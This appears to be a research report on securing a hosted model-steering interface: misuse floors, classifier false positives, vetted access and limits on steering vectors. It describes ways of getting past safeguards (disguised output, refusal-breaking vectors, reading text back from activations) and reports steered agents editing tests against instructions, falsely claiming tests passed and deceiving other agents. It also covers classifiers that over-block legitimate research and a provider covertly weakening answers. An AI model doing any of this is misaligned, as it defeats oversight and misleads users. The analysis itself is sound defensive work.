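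Γ(q) = min Σ μ(a)·u_M(a), subject to Σ μ(a)·u_B(a) ≥ q

where u_B(a) is the answer's value to the tester and u_M(a) its value to the intruder. With the scores in the table, a provider that wants testers to get 0.7 does best by always explaining the cause, so Γ(0.7) is 0.4.

Suppose an intruder can send the same request as a tester, claim the same job and answer any follow-up question the same way. The safeguard then has the same evidence about both, however many questions it asks, so it gives both the same mix of answers. Since that mix is worth at least q to testers, it is worth at least Γ(q) to the intruder. The provider can do no better than to pick the best mix and give it to everyone.

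The theorem requires every useful answer to have some malicious use. Otherwise the provider could give the harmless useful answers, and Γ(q) might be zero. It also requires that attackers can copy the evidence, meaning that they can reproduce what a legitimate user would write. If they can do this only imperfectly, the floor drops by at most the distance between the real behaviour and the best imitation, where 0 means that the two are indistinguishable. In the example, a distance of 0.1 would leave a floor of at least 0.3. When both conditions hold, a provider can't offer useful answers and reliable safety while giving access to anyone who asks.

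The theorem's conditions are easier to defend than any estimate of the floor's size. The paper cites a documented case of cyber misuse in which the attackers split up their task and falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. But the theorem shows only that the floor is above zero, and the paper acknowledges that it may be small in a real service. Measuring it would require scoring the answers that a particular model can give. The result also assumes the worst attacker, who knows the safeguard and imitates a legitimate user well. Many real attackers are careless and say what they want, and a text classifier can catch them.

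Splitting a task over many conversations doesn't lower the floor either. If the help from each session adds up, the floors do too, so ten sessions like the one in the table would give the intruder at least 4 in total. In the paper, the safeguard can remember every earlier session, but even then it can't bring the total below the combined floor unless the history contains something attackers can't copy.

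Steering causes none of this. An unsteered model that makes its own refusals faces the same floor, because it too has only the user's word for the purpose. Steering could raise the floor, though. A model with intact safety training can write the partial answers in the middle of the table, whereas a classifier can only pass or block what the model has written. If steering made the model write the complete exploit every time, the provider could only mix exploits with refusals. To give testers their 0.7, it would have to let 70% of requests succeed, and intruders would then get 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, instead of 0.4. Passing blocked requests to an unsteered model would restore some of the partial answers.

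### What it costs to disguise the output

Users can also get a model to disguise harmful text or scatter it in pieces so that a classifier doesn't recognise it, although exchange classifiers make this harder.

Disguise also makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in plain text, 32.3% under one attack that combined split requests with disguised answers, and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25%. The first attack therefore left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second with about half.

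Steering that only weakens refusals seems to degrade a model far less than that. Korznikov and colleagues' Llama model lost under 1% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test at strengths that produced harmful answers. But the loss depends on the target. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while answers from two models that were only prompted to show the behaviours averaged 79 and 82 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. The experiments used a wide range of strengths, and quality fell steadily as strength rose, so these averages probably overstate the loss for a user who finds a good setting.

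Steering away a model's refusals is easy, but a user who then disguises the output to hide it from the text classifier would still get less accurate answers. The GPQA questions are ordinary science that a model would normally answer, so the drop in accuracy presumably came from the disguise and had little to do with refusals. The classifier therefore has a real benefit, because it forces the user back to a method that damages the answers.

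Steering itself might be able to produce disguised text more easily, but there is some reason to doubt it. A disguise is useful only if the reader can reliably undo it, and Bas and Novak found that steering was unreliable at making a model follow exact writing rules. It worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than a plain instruction. It also struggled to supply specific knowledge. However, their model was small, and they weren't testing disguises.

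The larger uncertainty is whether disguising text still reduces a model's capabilities as much as it did. Cunningham and colleagues tested only two attacks, and the gap between 32.3% and 49% led them to expect that attackers could find others that reduce capabilities less. Claude Opus 4 is also more than a year old. The later paper on attacks against Anthropic's deployed classifier is titled *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which suggests that the reduction may be small. A provider shouldn't rely on the 2025 figures for a newer model without repeating the test.

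### Harmful conduct in harmless words

Steering can also change how a model treats people, and the output may then contain no forbidden topic for a classifier to detect. Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours included deception, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering produced this group of behaviours about as well as prompting did, with average scores of 71 and 69. Sycophancy and power-seeking were among the traits where steering had the biggest advantage over prompting. A flattering answer to someone's business plan contains nothing that a weapons classifier would recognise, and even a broad classifier might pass it as encouragement.

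The problem is more serious for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied agents that cheat on coding tasks in *Breaking Bad*. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating. They then built a vector for a task going badly from the contrast between the two sets.

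Researchers tested a steering vector on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, using coding tasks with contradictory tests. No honest solution can pass such tests, so the right response is to report the contradiction. Editing the tests counts as cheating, and the instructions forbid it. On one task the unsteered agent cheated in 41% of runs. Adding the vector at an eighth of the typical length of the activations raised the rate to 75%, and adding it at a quarter raised it to 87%. General ability stayed largely stable over this range. The steered agent noticed the contradiction as often as the unsteered one but gave up on honest fixes sooner.

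The agent justified its edits with excuses such as a typo in the test. To a classifier that screens for dangerous subjects, this looks like a programmer correcting a small mistake. The transcript contains both the instructions and the actions that violate them, so a classifier that read all of it could in principle detect the cheating. It would need rules about obeying instructions and would have to compare each action with the task.

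Steering in the opposite direction reduced cheating, but at high strength it often led the agent to report false results. On another task, where the unsteered agent cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting the vector at a quarter of the activations' length cut the rate to 39%, and subtracting it at half their length cut it to zero. But in 13 of 20 runs at that higher strength, the agent repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even just after a tool's output showed that it had failed. Someone could steer this way with good intentions, to make an agent less discouraged, and get one that misreports its work.

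The evidence that steering can make an agent cheat more often comes so far from only one task and one model, and the researchers chose that task because its baseline cheating rate left room for an increase. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, the same internal state was as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated, so the vector may matter less in that model.

A lie can be even harder to spot than a forbidden edit, because the transcript may not contain the truth. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested deception in a game where one agent has information the others lack, including which room is deadly. The informed agent, again Qwen3.6-27B, could warn the others or mislead them. The researchers steered it towards honesty at four strengths, with 49 runs at each. As the strength increased, deception fell from 67% of runs to 35%, 4% and 0%. The share of runs in which at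 least one other agent entered the deadly room fell from 80% to 69%, 12% and 0%.

This steering made the agent less deceptive, which doesn't prove that steering in the opposite direction would have made it more deceptive. It does show that a vector can determine whether an agent lies, at least in one game. The sentence "The room on the left is safe" is harmless if true. A classifier would need information about the game's layout to flag it, and a classifier that screens a hosted model usually has no such information about the user's environment.

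How much this matters to a provider depends on who is affected. Users who turn up flattery in their own chats are mostly choosing for themselves, although OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that flattery can hurt the recipient. A company that steers a model for its customers chooses for people who never see the vector. An agent can harm outsiders by changing files it has no permission to change or by misleading other agents. In these cases, checking actions is often simpler than improving the classifier. For example, the coding agent could not have edited the tests if its access to them had been read-only.

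### Text recovered from activations

A steering interface may also return activations, because researchers want to see what a vector does inside the model. If the provider blocks a harmful answer but returns the activations that the model computed while writing it, the user may still be able to read the answer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different texts always produce different activations, and it gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the activations at each position depend on all the text up to that position, so the activations from a response encode the response as well as the prompt.

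An activation can hold more than enough information to identify the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, which take up about 65,000 bits if the provider stores them at 16 bits each, nearly 4,000 times as many as needed. The mathematical result concerns ordinary activations and not steered ones, but it would be unwise to rely on a steering vector to scramble the text.

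A short list of labelled features reveals much less than the full vectors. It might show that a blocked answer was about chemistry, which the user already knows, without showing the quantities or the steps. The risk grows with the number of values the interface returns per token.

Returned activations could also expose text that the user was never meant to see. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking, but activations recorded while a model reasons would give the user that reasoning in a form the classifiers don't read. If the interface sends activations as the model writes, they may also reach the user before the output classifier has judged the words they encode, and the user keeps them even if the response is then stopped.

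## What false positives cost, and whom

A provider can catch more misuse by broadening a classifier's rules or lowering its threshold, but either change also blocks more harmless exchanges. Most users hardly notice, but the extra blocks affect people whose legitimate work looks like misuse, and a steering interface attracts some of them.

### How much traffic classifiers refuse

Anthropic has published refusal rates for seven versions of its weapons classifiers. The first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues and the other four from Cunningham and colleagues.

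| System | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 revision, all four kinds of weapon | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 revision, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 3,800 |
| 2026, input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730 |
| 2026, exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| 2026, two-stage text cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
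| 2026, production system with probe | 0.050% | 500 |

The prototype was so strict because the team prioritized robustness. For the revision they greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and reworded the training examples in more ways. They measured the 0.38 points on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The 0.38 points correspond to 19 conversations, so the sampling error is about ±0.17 points.

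The two revised systems used the same method with different constitutions. The one that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused over four times as much as the one that covered only chemical weapons. A provider that adds a broad classifier because steering has weakened the model's refusals should expect a similar increase in refusals from covering more topics.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% figure from 2025. Their own version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they changed the architecture. A likely reason is that they set thresholds that block less. They allowed 0.1% refusals on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to 0.5 extra percentage points on its longer conversations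 and 5% on its single questions. The older paper also measured refusals per conversation and the newer one per query, and a conversation has more chances to trigger a block.

### What a flag rate leaves out

All of these numbers are flag rates or close to it. They count every block, including the correct ones. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the recall and φ the false-positive rate, then

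flag rate = π·r + (1 − π)·φ

At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 flags. If 10 of those exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 9, the other 491 flags are false. The false-positive rate is then 491 out of 999,990, which is also about 0.05%, yet about 98% of the people the classifier blocked had done nothing wrong.

The same 500 flags could look much better if misuse were more common. At 90% recall:

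| Harmful exchanges per million | Caught | False positives | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 82% |
| 400 | 360 | 140 | 28% |

A provider can't tell from the flag rate alone which row it is in. When misuse is rare, the flag rate also depends very little on recall. In the first row, a classifier that missed all 10 harmful exchanges would still raise 491 flags, for a flag rate of 0.049%. Somebody has to read a sample of the flags to learn how many are wrong.

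### Who gets blocked

In practice, false positives cluster on certain subjects. If they were spread evenly across users at a rate of 0.05%, someone who sent 1,000 harmless prompts would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block, which would be a nuisance.

Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical weapons classifiers on 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry from WildChat. The model alone refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase they caused on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry exam questions in MMLU and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. The team thinks the classifiers didn't understand the advanced material well enough to recognize it as harmless. Larger classifiers with the same robustness generally made fewer of these mistakes.

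Two classifiers with the same refusal rate on general traffic can wrongly flag scientists at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a total block on one field. Wybitul estimated that only 0.85% of queries to Claude concern pathogens, and argued from this that extra checks on all of them would affect few people. By the same estimate, a classifier could refuse every pathogen query, including those from biologists who study pathogens, and add less than one percentage point to the overall refusal rate.

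Steering users are probably worse off than other users under a text classifier, partly because some of them study refusals and have to send harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues sent each model 100,000 such requests in their test of random directions alone. On a hosted service, an input classifier would stop most of these. The blocks would be correct under the classifier's rules, so even a perfectly measured false-positive rate would leave out the harm to this kind of research.

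Classifiers can also distort research results. If a steered model complies with 4.6% of harmful requests and an output classifier catches 95% of the harmful answers, a researcher who counts only those that get through will measure a compliance rate of 0.23% and may conclude that the steering vector is nearly harmless.

Garbled text can also cause false positives. Sharma and colleagues' template for the input classifier includes an instruction to flag any conversation too obfuscated to understand, because attackers use codes. A researcher who increases the strength of a steering vector to find where the model breaks down will get unintelligible text from innocent prompts. An input classifier could then block the user's second message, and an exchange classifier with the same rule could stop the first response.

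Published figures mostly describe relative improvements, so it is hard to tell how often classifiers wrongly block working researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a retrained biology classifier had cut biology-related blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. Without the starting rate, readers can't work out what share of harmless biology questions the classifier still blocks. The improvement was also mainly in health questions, education and clinical work. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so many professional biologists may see almost no improvement.

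### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits for false positives on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals.

Those limits made sense for a model that still refused. A classifier's miss often does no damage when the model has already declined to answer, and steering removes some of that protection. Bayes' rule shows how far the threshold should move:

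odds of harm given the score = odds of harm beforehand × L

where L is how much more common that score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. Suppose the provider blocks a response when harm is more likely than not, which means odds of 1. In the worked example, steering raised the number of harmful drafts from 10 to 170. Harmless traffic stays the same, so the odds beforehand are 17 times as high, and so are the odds at every score. A score that used to mean odds of 1 to 17, or a 5.6% chance of harm, now means an even chance. The provider should block there, although the classifier's own reading of the text hasn't changed.

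How much the false-positive rate must rise to offset steering depends on how well the classifier separates harmful text from harmless text. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful text at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and its scores for harmful and harmless text follow bell curves of equal width. To bring delivered harm back to its level before steering, the miss rate has to fall to about 0.3%, which raises the false-positive rate to about 1.5%, nearly thirty times its original level.

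The provider can limit the damage by applying the lower threshold only to requests that carry a steering vector. If these requests make up 2% of traffic, the overall false-positive rate would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.08%, even though steering users would get nearly thirty times as many wrongful blocks.

A strict threshold is also easier to accept when each block disrupts the user less. Anthropic reduces the disruption for Fable 5 users by falling back to weaker models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. This works well for someone who wants an answer about a lab result, but it doesn't help someone steering the model, because a vector made from one model's activations has no meaning in another's, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is no evidence of how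 Fable behaves.

Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier LLM development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It says charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks, and it chose these categories because they have its lowest false-positive rates. The checks cover files, search results and the model's memory as well as the user's message, so people can trigger a block with text they never typed.

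### Complaints and what developers replied

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious classifiers, and complaints began within hours. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless questions. Anthropic had warned this would happen and said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many prompts, so that figure can't be compared directly with the percentages for queries.

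The angriest reaction was to a much rarer intervention. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to the model's 319-page system card, Fable would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic, less than the flag rate of its production weapons classifiers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected that the company was underhandedly taking away tools he needed for his research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought the limits would also slow medical research that depends on AI.

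Anthropic apologised within a day, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the intervention visible. Its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

If a provider secretly weakens an answer, a researcher studying steering can't tell whether the steering vector or the safeguard made the model worse. This can spoil the whole experiment, while an open refusal loses the researcher only one data point.

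Security workers have similar complaints about other companies. Many have run into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Anthropic defends its biology classifier on the grounds that building a more precise one before launch would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. The classifier at launch had a wide safety margin, meaning that it blocked content Anthropic considered very likely harmless. To shrink the margin, the company consulted outside and internal experts, rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier.

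In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from a new policy that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the rules as well as the classifier.

Some blocked scientists may be true positives. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) summarises five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. After Claude refused, the user used VPNs to reach less restricted models. Vaccine research uses many of the same methods, so a reviewer who saw only the text of the application could reasonably have put it in either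 column of the base-rate table.

### Vetted access

Vetting helps with this by giving the provider evidence about the person that isn't in the text. It also changes the odds of misuse. If misuse were 17 times rarer among vetted steering users than among steering users in general, that would cancel the seventeenfold increase in the worked example, and the provider could go back to its original threshold.

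Goodfire made the earliest offer aimed at people who steer models. McGrath explains in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company removed features linked to harmful content from Ember, its former steering service, and let safety researchers apply by email for access to them. The offer covered only the features, so a researcher granted access to one might still have run into Ember's input and output filters when testing its effects.

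Wybitul proposes a more systematic approach, in which experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk, and the provider would attach a credential to each. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An existing identity service costs under $2 per user. A classifier identifies the category of the model's output, and the system checks whether the user holds the required credential. When the classifier is unsure, the system could allow the answer and log it for review instead of refusing.

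His best argument is that the scheme need not leave anyone worse off. If the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or verify themselves and get the answer. That holds as long as the provider doesn't use the scheme to justify restricting more topics, though he recommends such restrictions in some fields. He acknowledges that linking names to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in some countries can't get the certificates.

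Large developers now run programmes of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue gives them the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them separate models trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits:

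| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because the model refused nearly all of them anyway. Blue is meant for less extreme work, where OpenAI says the safeguards had been getting in the way. With a steering interface, users could weaken the model's refusals with a vector, and the classifiers would become the main obstacle to legitimate work. A vetted tier for steering would therefore have to relax the classifiers in particular.

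OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, restricts what users may do and requires legal attestations in exchange for access. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed hardware security keys, which make stolen accounts harder to use. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that full access to the model's hacking abilities went first to a small group that included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration.

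Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Vetted organisations get Mythos through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which replaces some of the blocking with later checks.

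Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the difference between their scores on a test shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference of 0.7 points. This is encouraging, but it is an average over many kinds of science. Anthropic's comparison gives only the Mythos score for hacking and protein design, where the blocks should lower scores most.

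Vetting is weak in cases like the grant application. Many schemes would accept an affiliation with a research institute as proof of good faith, but in that case the affiliation made the request more worrying. Checking credentials keeps out impostors, but it doesn't show what a real scientist's employer intends. It also favours people at established institutions over students and independent researchers.

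OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes are for security workers and life scientists, so they may not cover researchers who study refusals. These researchers can work on open models, as Korznikov and colleagues mostly did, and run them without any classifier. But when hosted services block them, outsiders learn less about the closed models that more people use.

A provider could reduce that burden on researchers without releasing harmful text by running a researcher's vector on a fixed set of harmful requests, having a judge label the responses, and returning only the compliance rate. An attacker could use the same rates to pick the most effective vector, so the provider would have to vet users of this service too. Researchers would also have to trust labels they couldn't check, and judges disagree widely about steered text.

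## What limits on steering still have to do

Text classifiers leave gaps, and a provider can close some of them by restricting steering. Every restriction also makes the steering interface less useful to the researchers it is meant for, so it matters which restrictions close gaps.

### Limits that providers have used

Users could not control the steering in Anthropic's first public experiment, *Golden Gate Claude*. It was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered towards a single feature, the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stayed online for 24 hours.

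In its 2024 beta, Anthropic let selected developers steer a subset of Claude's features. On the sign-up form, it asked applicants who they were and how they would use the interface, and warned that it couldn't admit everyone. Developers had to agree not to use steering in production or customer-facing apps, and not to use it to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor what they submitted and revoke access at any time for any reason.

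Goodfire started with a long list of features for Ember and removed those that McGrath describes as associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered inputs and outputs, and allowed access to the removed features only after vetting.

Some of the uses Goodfire advertised for steering were hard to distinguish from weakening refusals. In November 2024, Goodfire told developers in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that steering could make a model engage in ways it had previously been unwilling to. The paper's example, "Conscious Llama", combined several features to make a model discuss consciousness in depth, which the base model did not do.

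### Why removing harmful features is not enough

Deleting dangerous features by label works only if their labels indicate the danger. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the most effective features had labels such as "brand identity", "physical positioning" and "technical implementations", which none of Goodfire's three categories would have covered.

Such features are not rare either. The paper has two versions, and in the one with lower counts, more than a third of the 1,000 features broke refusals on at least five of the 100 harmful requests. In the other, two thirds did, and the most effective feature broke refusals on 49 requests.

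A provider could ignore the labels and test every feature. Deleting every feature that got a harmful request through would leave 183 of the 1,000 by the lower counts. Allowing each feature up to four failures would leave 647 by the lower counts and 332 by the higher ones.

The remaining features still wouldn't be safe. Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that broke refusals in one category of request was often barely more likely than average to do so in another. If a feature breaks no refusals in 100 test requests, its failure rate on similar requests is below about 3% at 95% confidence, but the test is much weaker evidence about other kinds of request. Users may also combine features, and 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs.

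A short list of approved features is easier to test than vectors supplied by users. If a provider offers 50 features, one at a time and at three fixed strengths, there are 150 settings. Running 1,000 harmful requests through each produces 150,000 responses, which is practical. But researchers can study only the concepts the provider chose and can't try their own vectors, which rules out much of the work on why refusals fail.

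Deleting features from Ember also did little to keep them from determined users, because Goodfire planned to release the autoencoders behind Ember. Korznikov and colleagues took their features from Goodfire's public repository.

Korznikov and colleagues got harmful text through Goodfire's public interface, but they don't establish which filters were active. Their result therefore shows a gap in one deployment but doesn't show that text screening fails in principle.

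### Fewer harmful drafts

Limits on steering don't have to be perfect if a classifier checks what the model writes. If the limits cut compliance in the worked example from 17% to 5%, the model writes 50 harmful drafts per 1,000 requests instead of 170. A classifier with a 5% miss rate then lets through 2.5 drafts instead of 8.5, and one with a 20% miss rate lets through 10 instead of 34.

Limits on steering also reduce the need for a strict threshold. To bring delivered harm back to the original 0.5, the classifier can miss at most 1% of the 50 drafts with limits, or 0.3% of the 170 without them. If its scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.45% with limits and 1.5% without. Researchers may well prefer a limit on steering strength to three times as many wrongful blocks.

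**Capping the strength.** In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three open models towards corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Steering Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by 24.4 percentage points at a multiplier of 1.5, 8.0 at 1.0 and 0.4 at 0.5. A low cap was less effective against jailbreak prompts. The success rate of one jailbreak on Qwen2.5-14B rose by 17.5 points even at 0.5.

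The provider has to apply the cap to the length of the total steering vector, relative to the model's activations. Otherwise users could get around it by entering a longer vector or adding several together. A cap has little effect on everyday uses such as making answers shorter, but it prevents researchers from finding out how a model behaves under strong steering.

Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with random vectors weakened refusals most in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, peaking at layer 15, and much less in late layers. Confining users to late layers would therefore reduce the number of harmful drafts. It would also leave the earlier layers unsteered, so a probe could read their activations without that interference.

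The evidence on layers comes from a single harmful request, and the features that broke so many refusals acted about two thirds of the way through the model, so the cut-off might have to be quite late. Late steering may also be of little use. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the layers where steering changed harmless answers most included the one with the most prominent refusal direction. A rule that protects refusals by blocking steering at layers like that one would also block it at some of the layers where it is most effective.

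A provider could instead inspect each vector before using it. In five of the six models in the same audit, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction explained 85–91% of the variation in how much vectors changed the success of one jailbreak, but there was no such relationship in the smallest model. The audit tested only vectors made from contrasting examples. Korznikov and colleagues' harmful features had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction, so a screen based on overlap would probably miss many of them.

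Subtracting the part of a steering vector that lies along the refusal direction typically reduced the vector's effect on jailbreaks by only 15–25%, perhaps because refusal depends on more than one direction, or because later layers recreate what the subtraction removed.

Li and Kasneci got much better results by learning which direction to remove. They replaced the vector v with

v* = v − r(rᵀv)

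where r is a direction of length one, so the second term is the part of v that points along r. They searched for an r that kept the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered one to open with refusal words when given a harmful request. The search also had to keep the intended behaviour close to what the original vector produced, and to avoid extra refusals of harmless prompts.

The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests over three behaviours and seven scenarios, six of which used jailbreaks.

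| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors had 88–113% of the original effect on average, depending on the model. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's. The cleaning also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the search had not used.

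These results all come from vectors that nobody had designed to defeat refusals. With a hostile vector, the effect the user wants may be the harm the provider wants to remove, in which case the search can't keep one and delete the other. The method also needs prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, so a provider who receives 4,096 unlabelled numbers would first have to work out what behaviour they are meant to produce.

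Cleaning could suit a company that steers a model for its own customers, but it suits researchers less, because the model would no longer apply the vector they submitted. A provider that cleans vectors should return the cleaned vector v* with the response, so that researchers know what they measured. Someone who studies how steering weakens refusals would still need the model to apply the original vector.

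### Harm that the classifier does not cover

Limits on steering matter more in domains that no classifier covers. In the version of the worked example with only a weapons classifier, cutting compliance from 17% to 5% would reduce the harmful responses users receive from 122 to about 36, nearly all of them in other domains.

The provider could also let the unsteered model begin its answer and apply the user's vector only if that answer doesn't open with a refusal. This check would take little extra computation because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. It would cover every domain that refusal training covers, including fraud. It would fail when the prompt is innocuous and the vector supplies the topic, or when a jailbreak gets past the unsteered model.

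This check would also copy the model's mistakes, including needless refusals. Reducing those refusals is a common reason to steer, and Xiong and colleagues did it with one of their vectors. The check would rule out nearly every useful experiment in refusal research, so a provider would need to switch it off for vetted users.

Harmful conduct needs a different kind of limit, because a feature list doesn't reliably show which vectors will cause it. For example, the vector that made a coding agent cheat came from stories about everyday tasks going badly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects steering with emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change to a model causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. If steering often has this effect, a provider can't predict from a vector's purpose how it will affect conduct.

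A provider can limit who is exposed to a steered model's behavior. Anthropic's ban on customer-facing use addressed the case where a company steers a model without its customers knowing. A provider could also switch off tools while a steering vector is active, or give a steered agent read-only access to files. Researchers studying steered agents could run them in a sandbox, an environment where the agent's actions affect nothing outside. The tests would be less realistic, but researchers could still count how often an agent cheats or lies.

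### What the interface sends back

Returned activations can reveal text without going through the output classifier, so the provider has to limit them separately. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* recommends treating last-layer activations as being as sensitive as the original text. Even an inexact reconstruction can expose names, medical terms or financial figures.

The simplest rule is to release activations only after the output classifier has passed the response they came from. This is a small loss for researchers, who miss only the activations from blocked text. The rule doesn't protect a model's hidden reasoning unless the provider also withholds the activations recorded during that reasoning.

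Recovering input text from activations is harder when users don't have the model's weights. The attack in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* used the weights, and according to the paper, restricting access to them partly reduces the risk. Adding random noise to the activations may also help, but it makes them less accurate for research.

Activations may also reveal more than the text does. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a tool that turns a single token's activation into a verbal description. It tests whether these descriptions reveal things a model can't or won't state when asked, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. A text classifier could approve the essay without detecting that the activations reveal this information.

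A provider of a closed model also has a commercial reason to be careful about letting users enter custom steering vectors. To enter one, a user has to know the model's hidden dimension, the number of values in each activation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this number among the details that companies want to keep secret.

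But withholding all activations would hinder research. Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published work and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They found that interpretability researchers often need to inspect a model's internals as well as modify them, and that some researchers had dropped projects for lack of access. If a steering interface returned only text, researchers could see that a vector weakened a refusal but not what happened inside the model. A compromise would be to run common analyses on the server and return only the results, such as the average change along a chosen direction, because these reveal far less about any one response than the activations do.

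### Logging vectors and acting on accounts

A provider can't tell in advance which vectors are dangerous, but it can keep a record of the ones people use. For each steered request, it would log the prompt, the response, the vector, the layer, the strength and the classifier's scores. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, while storing the activations for a 1,000-token response from a 32-layer model would take about 260 megabytes.

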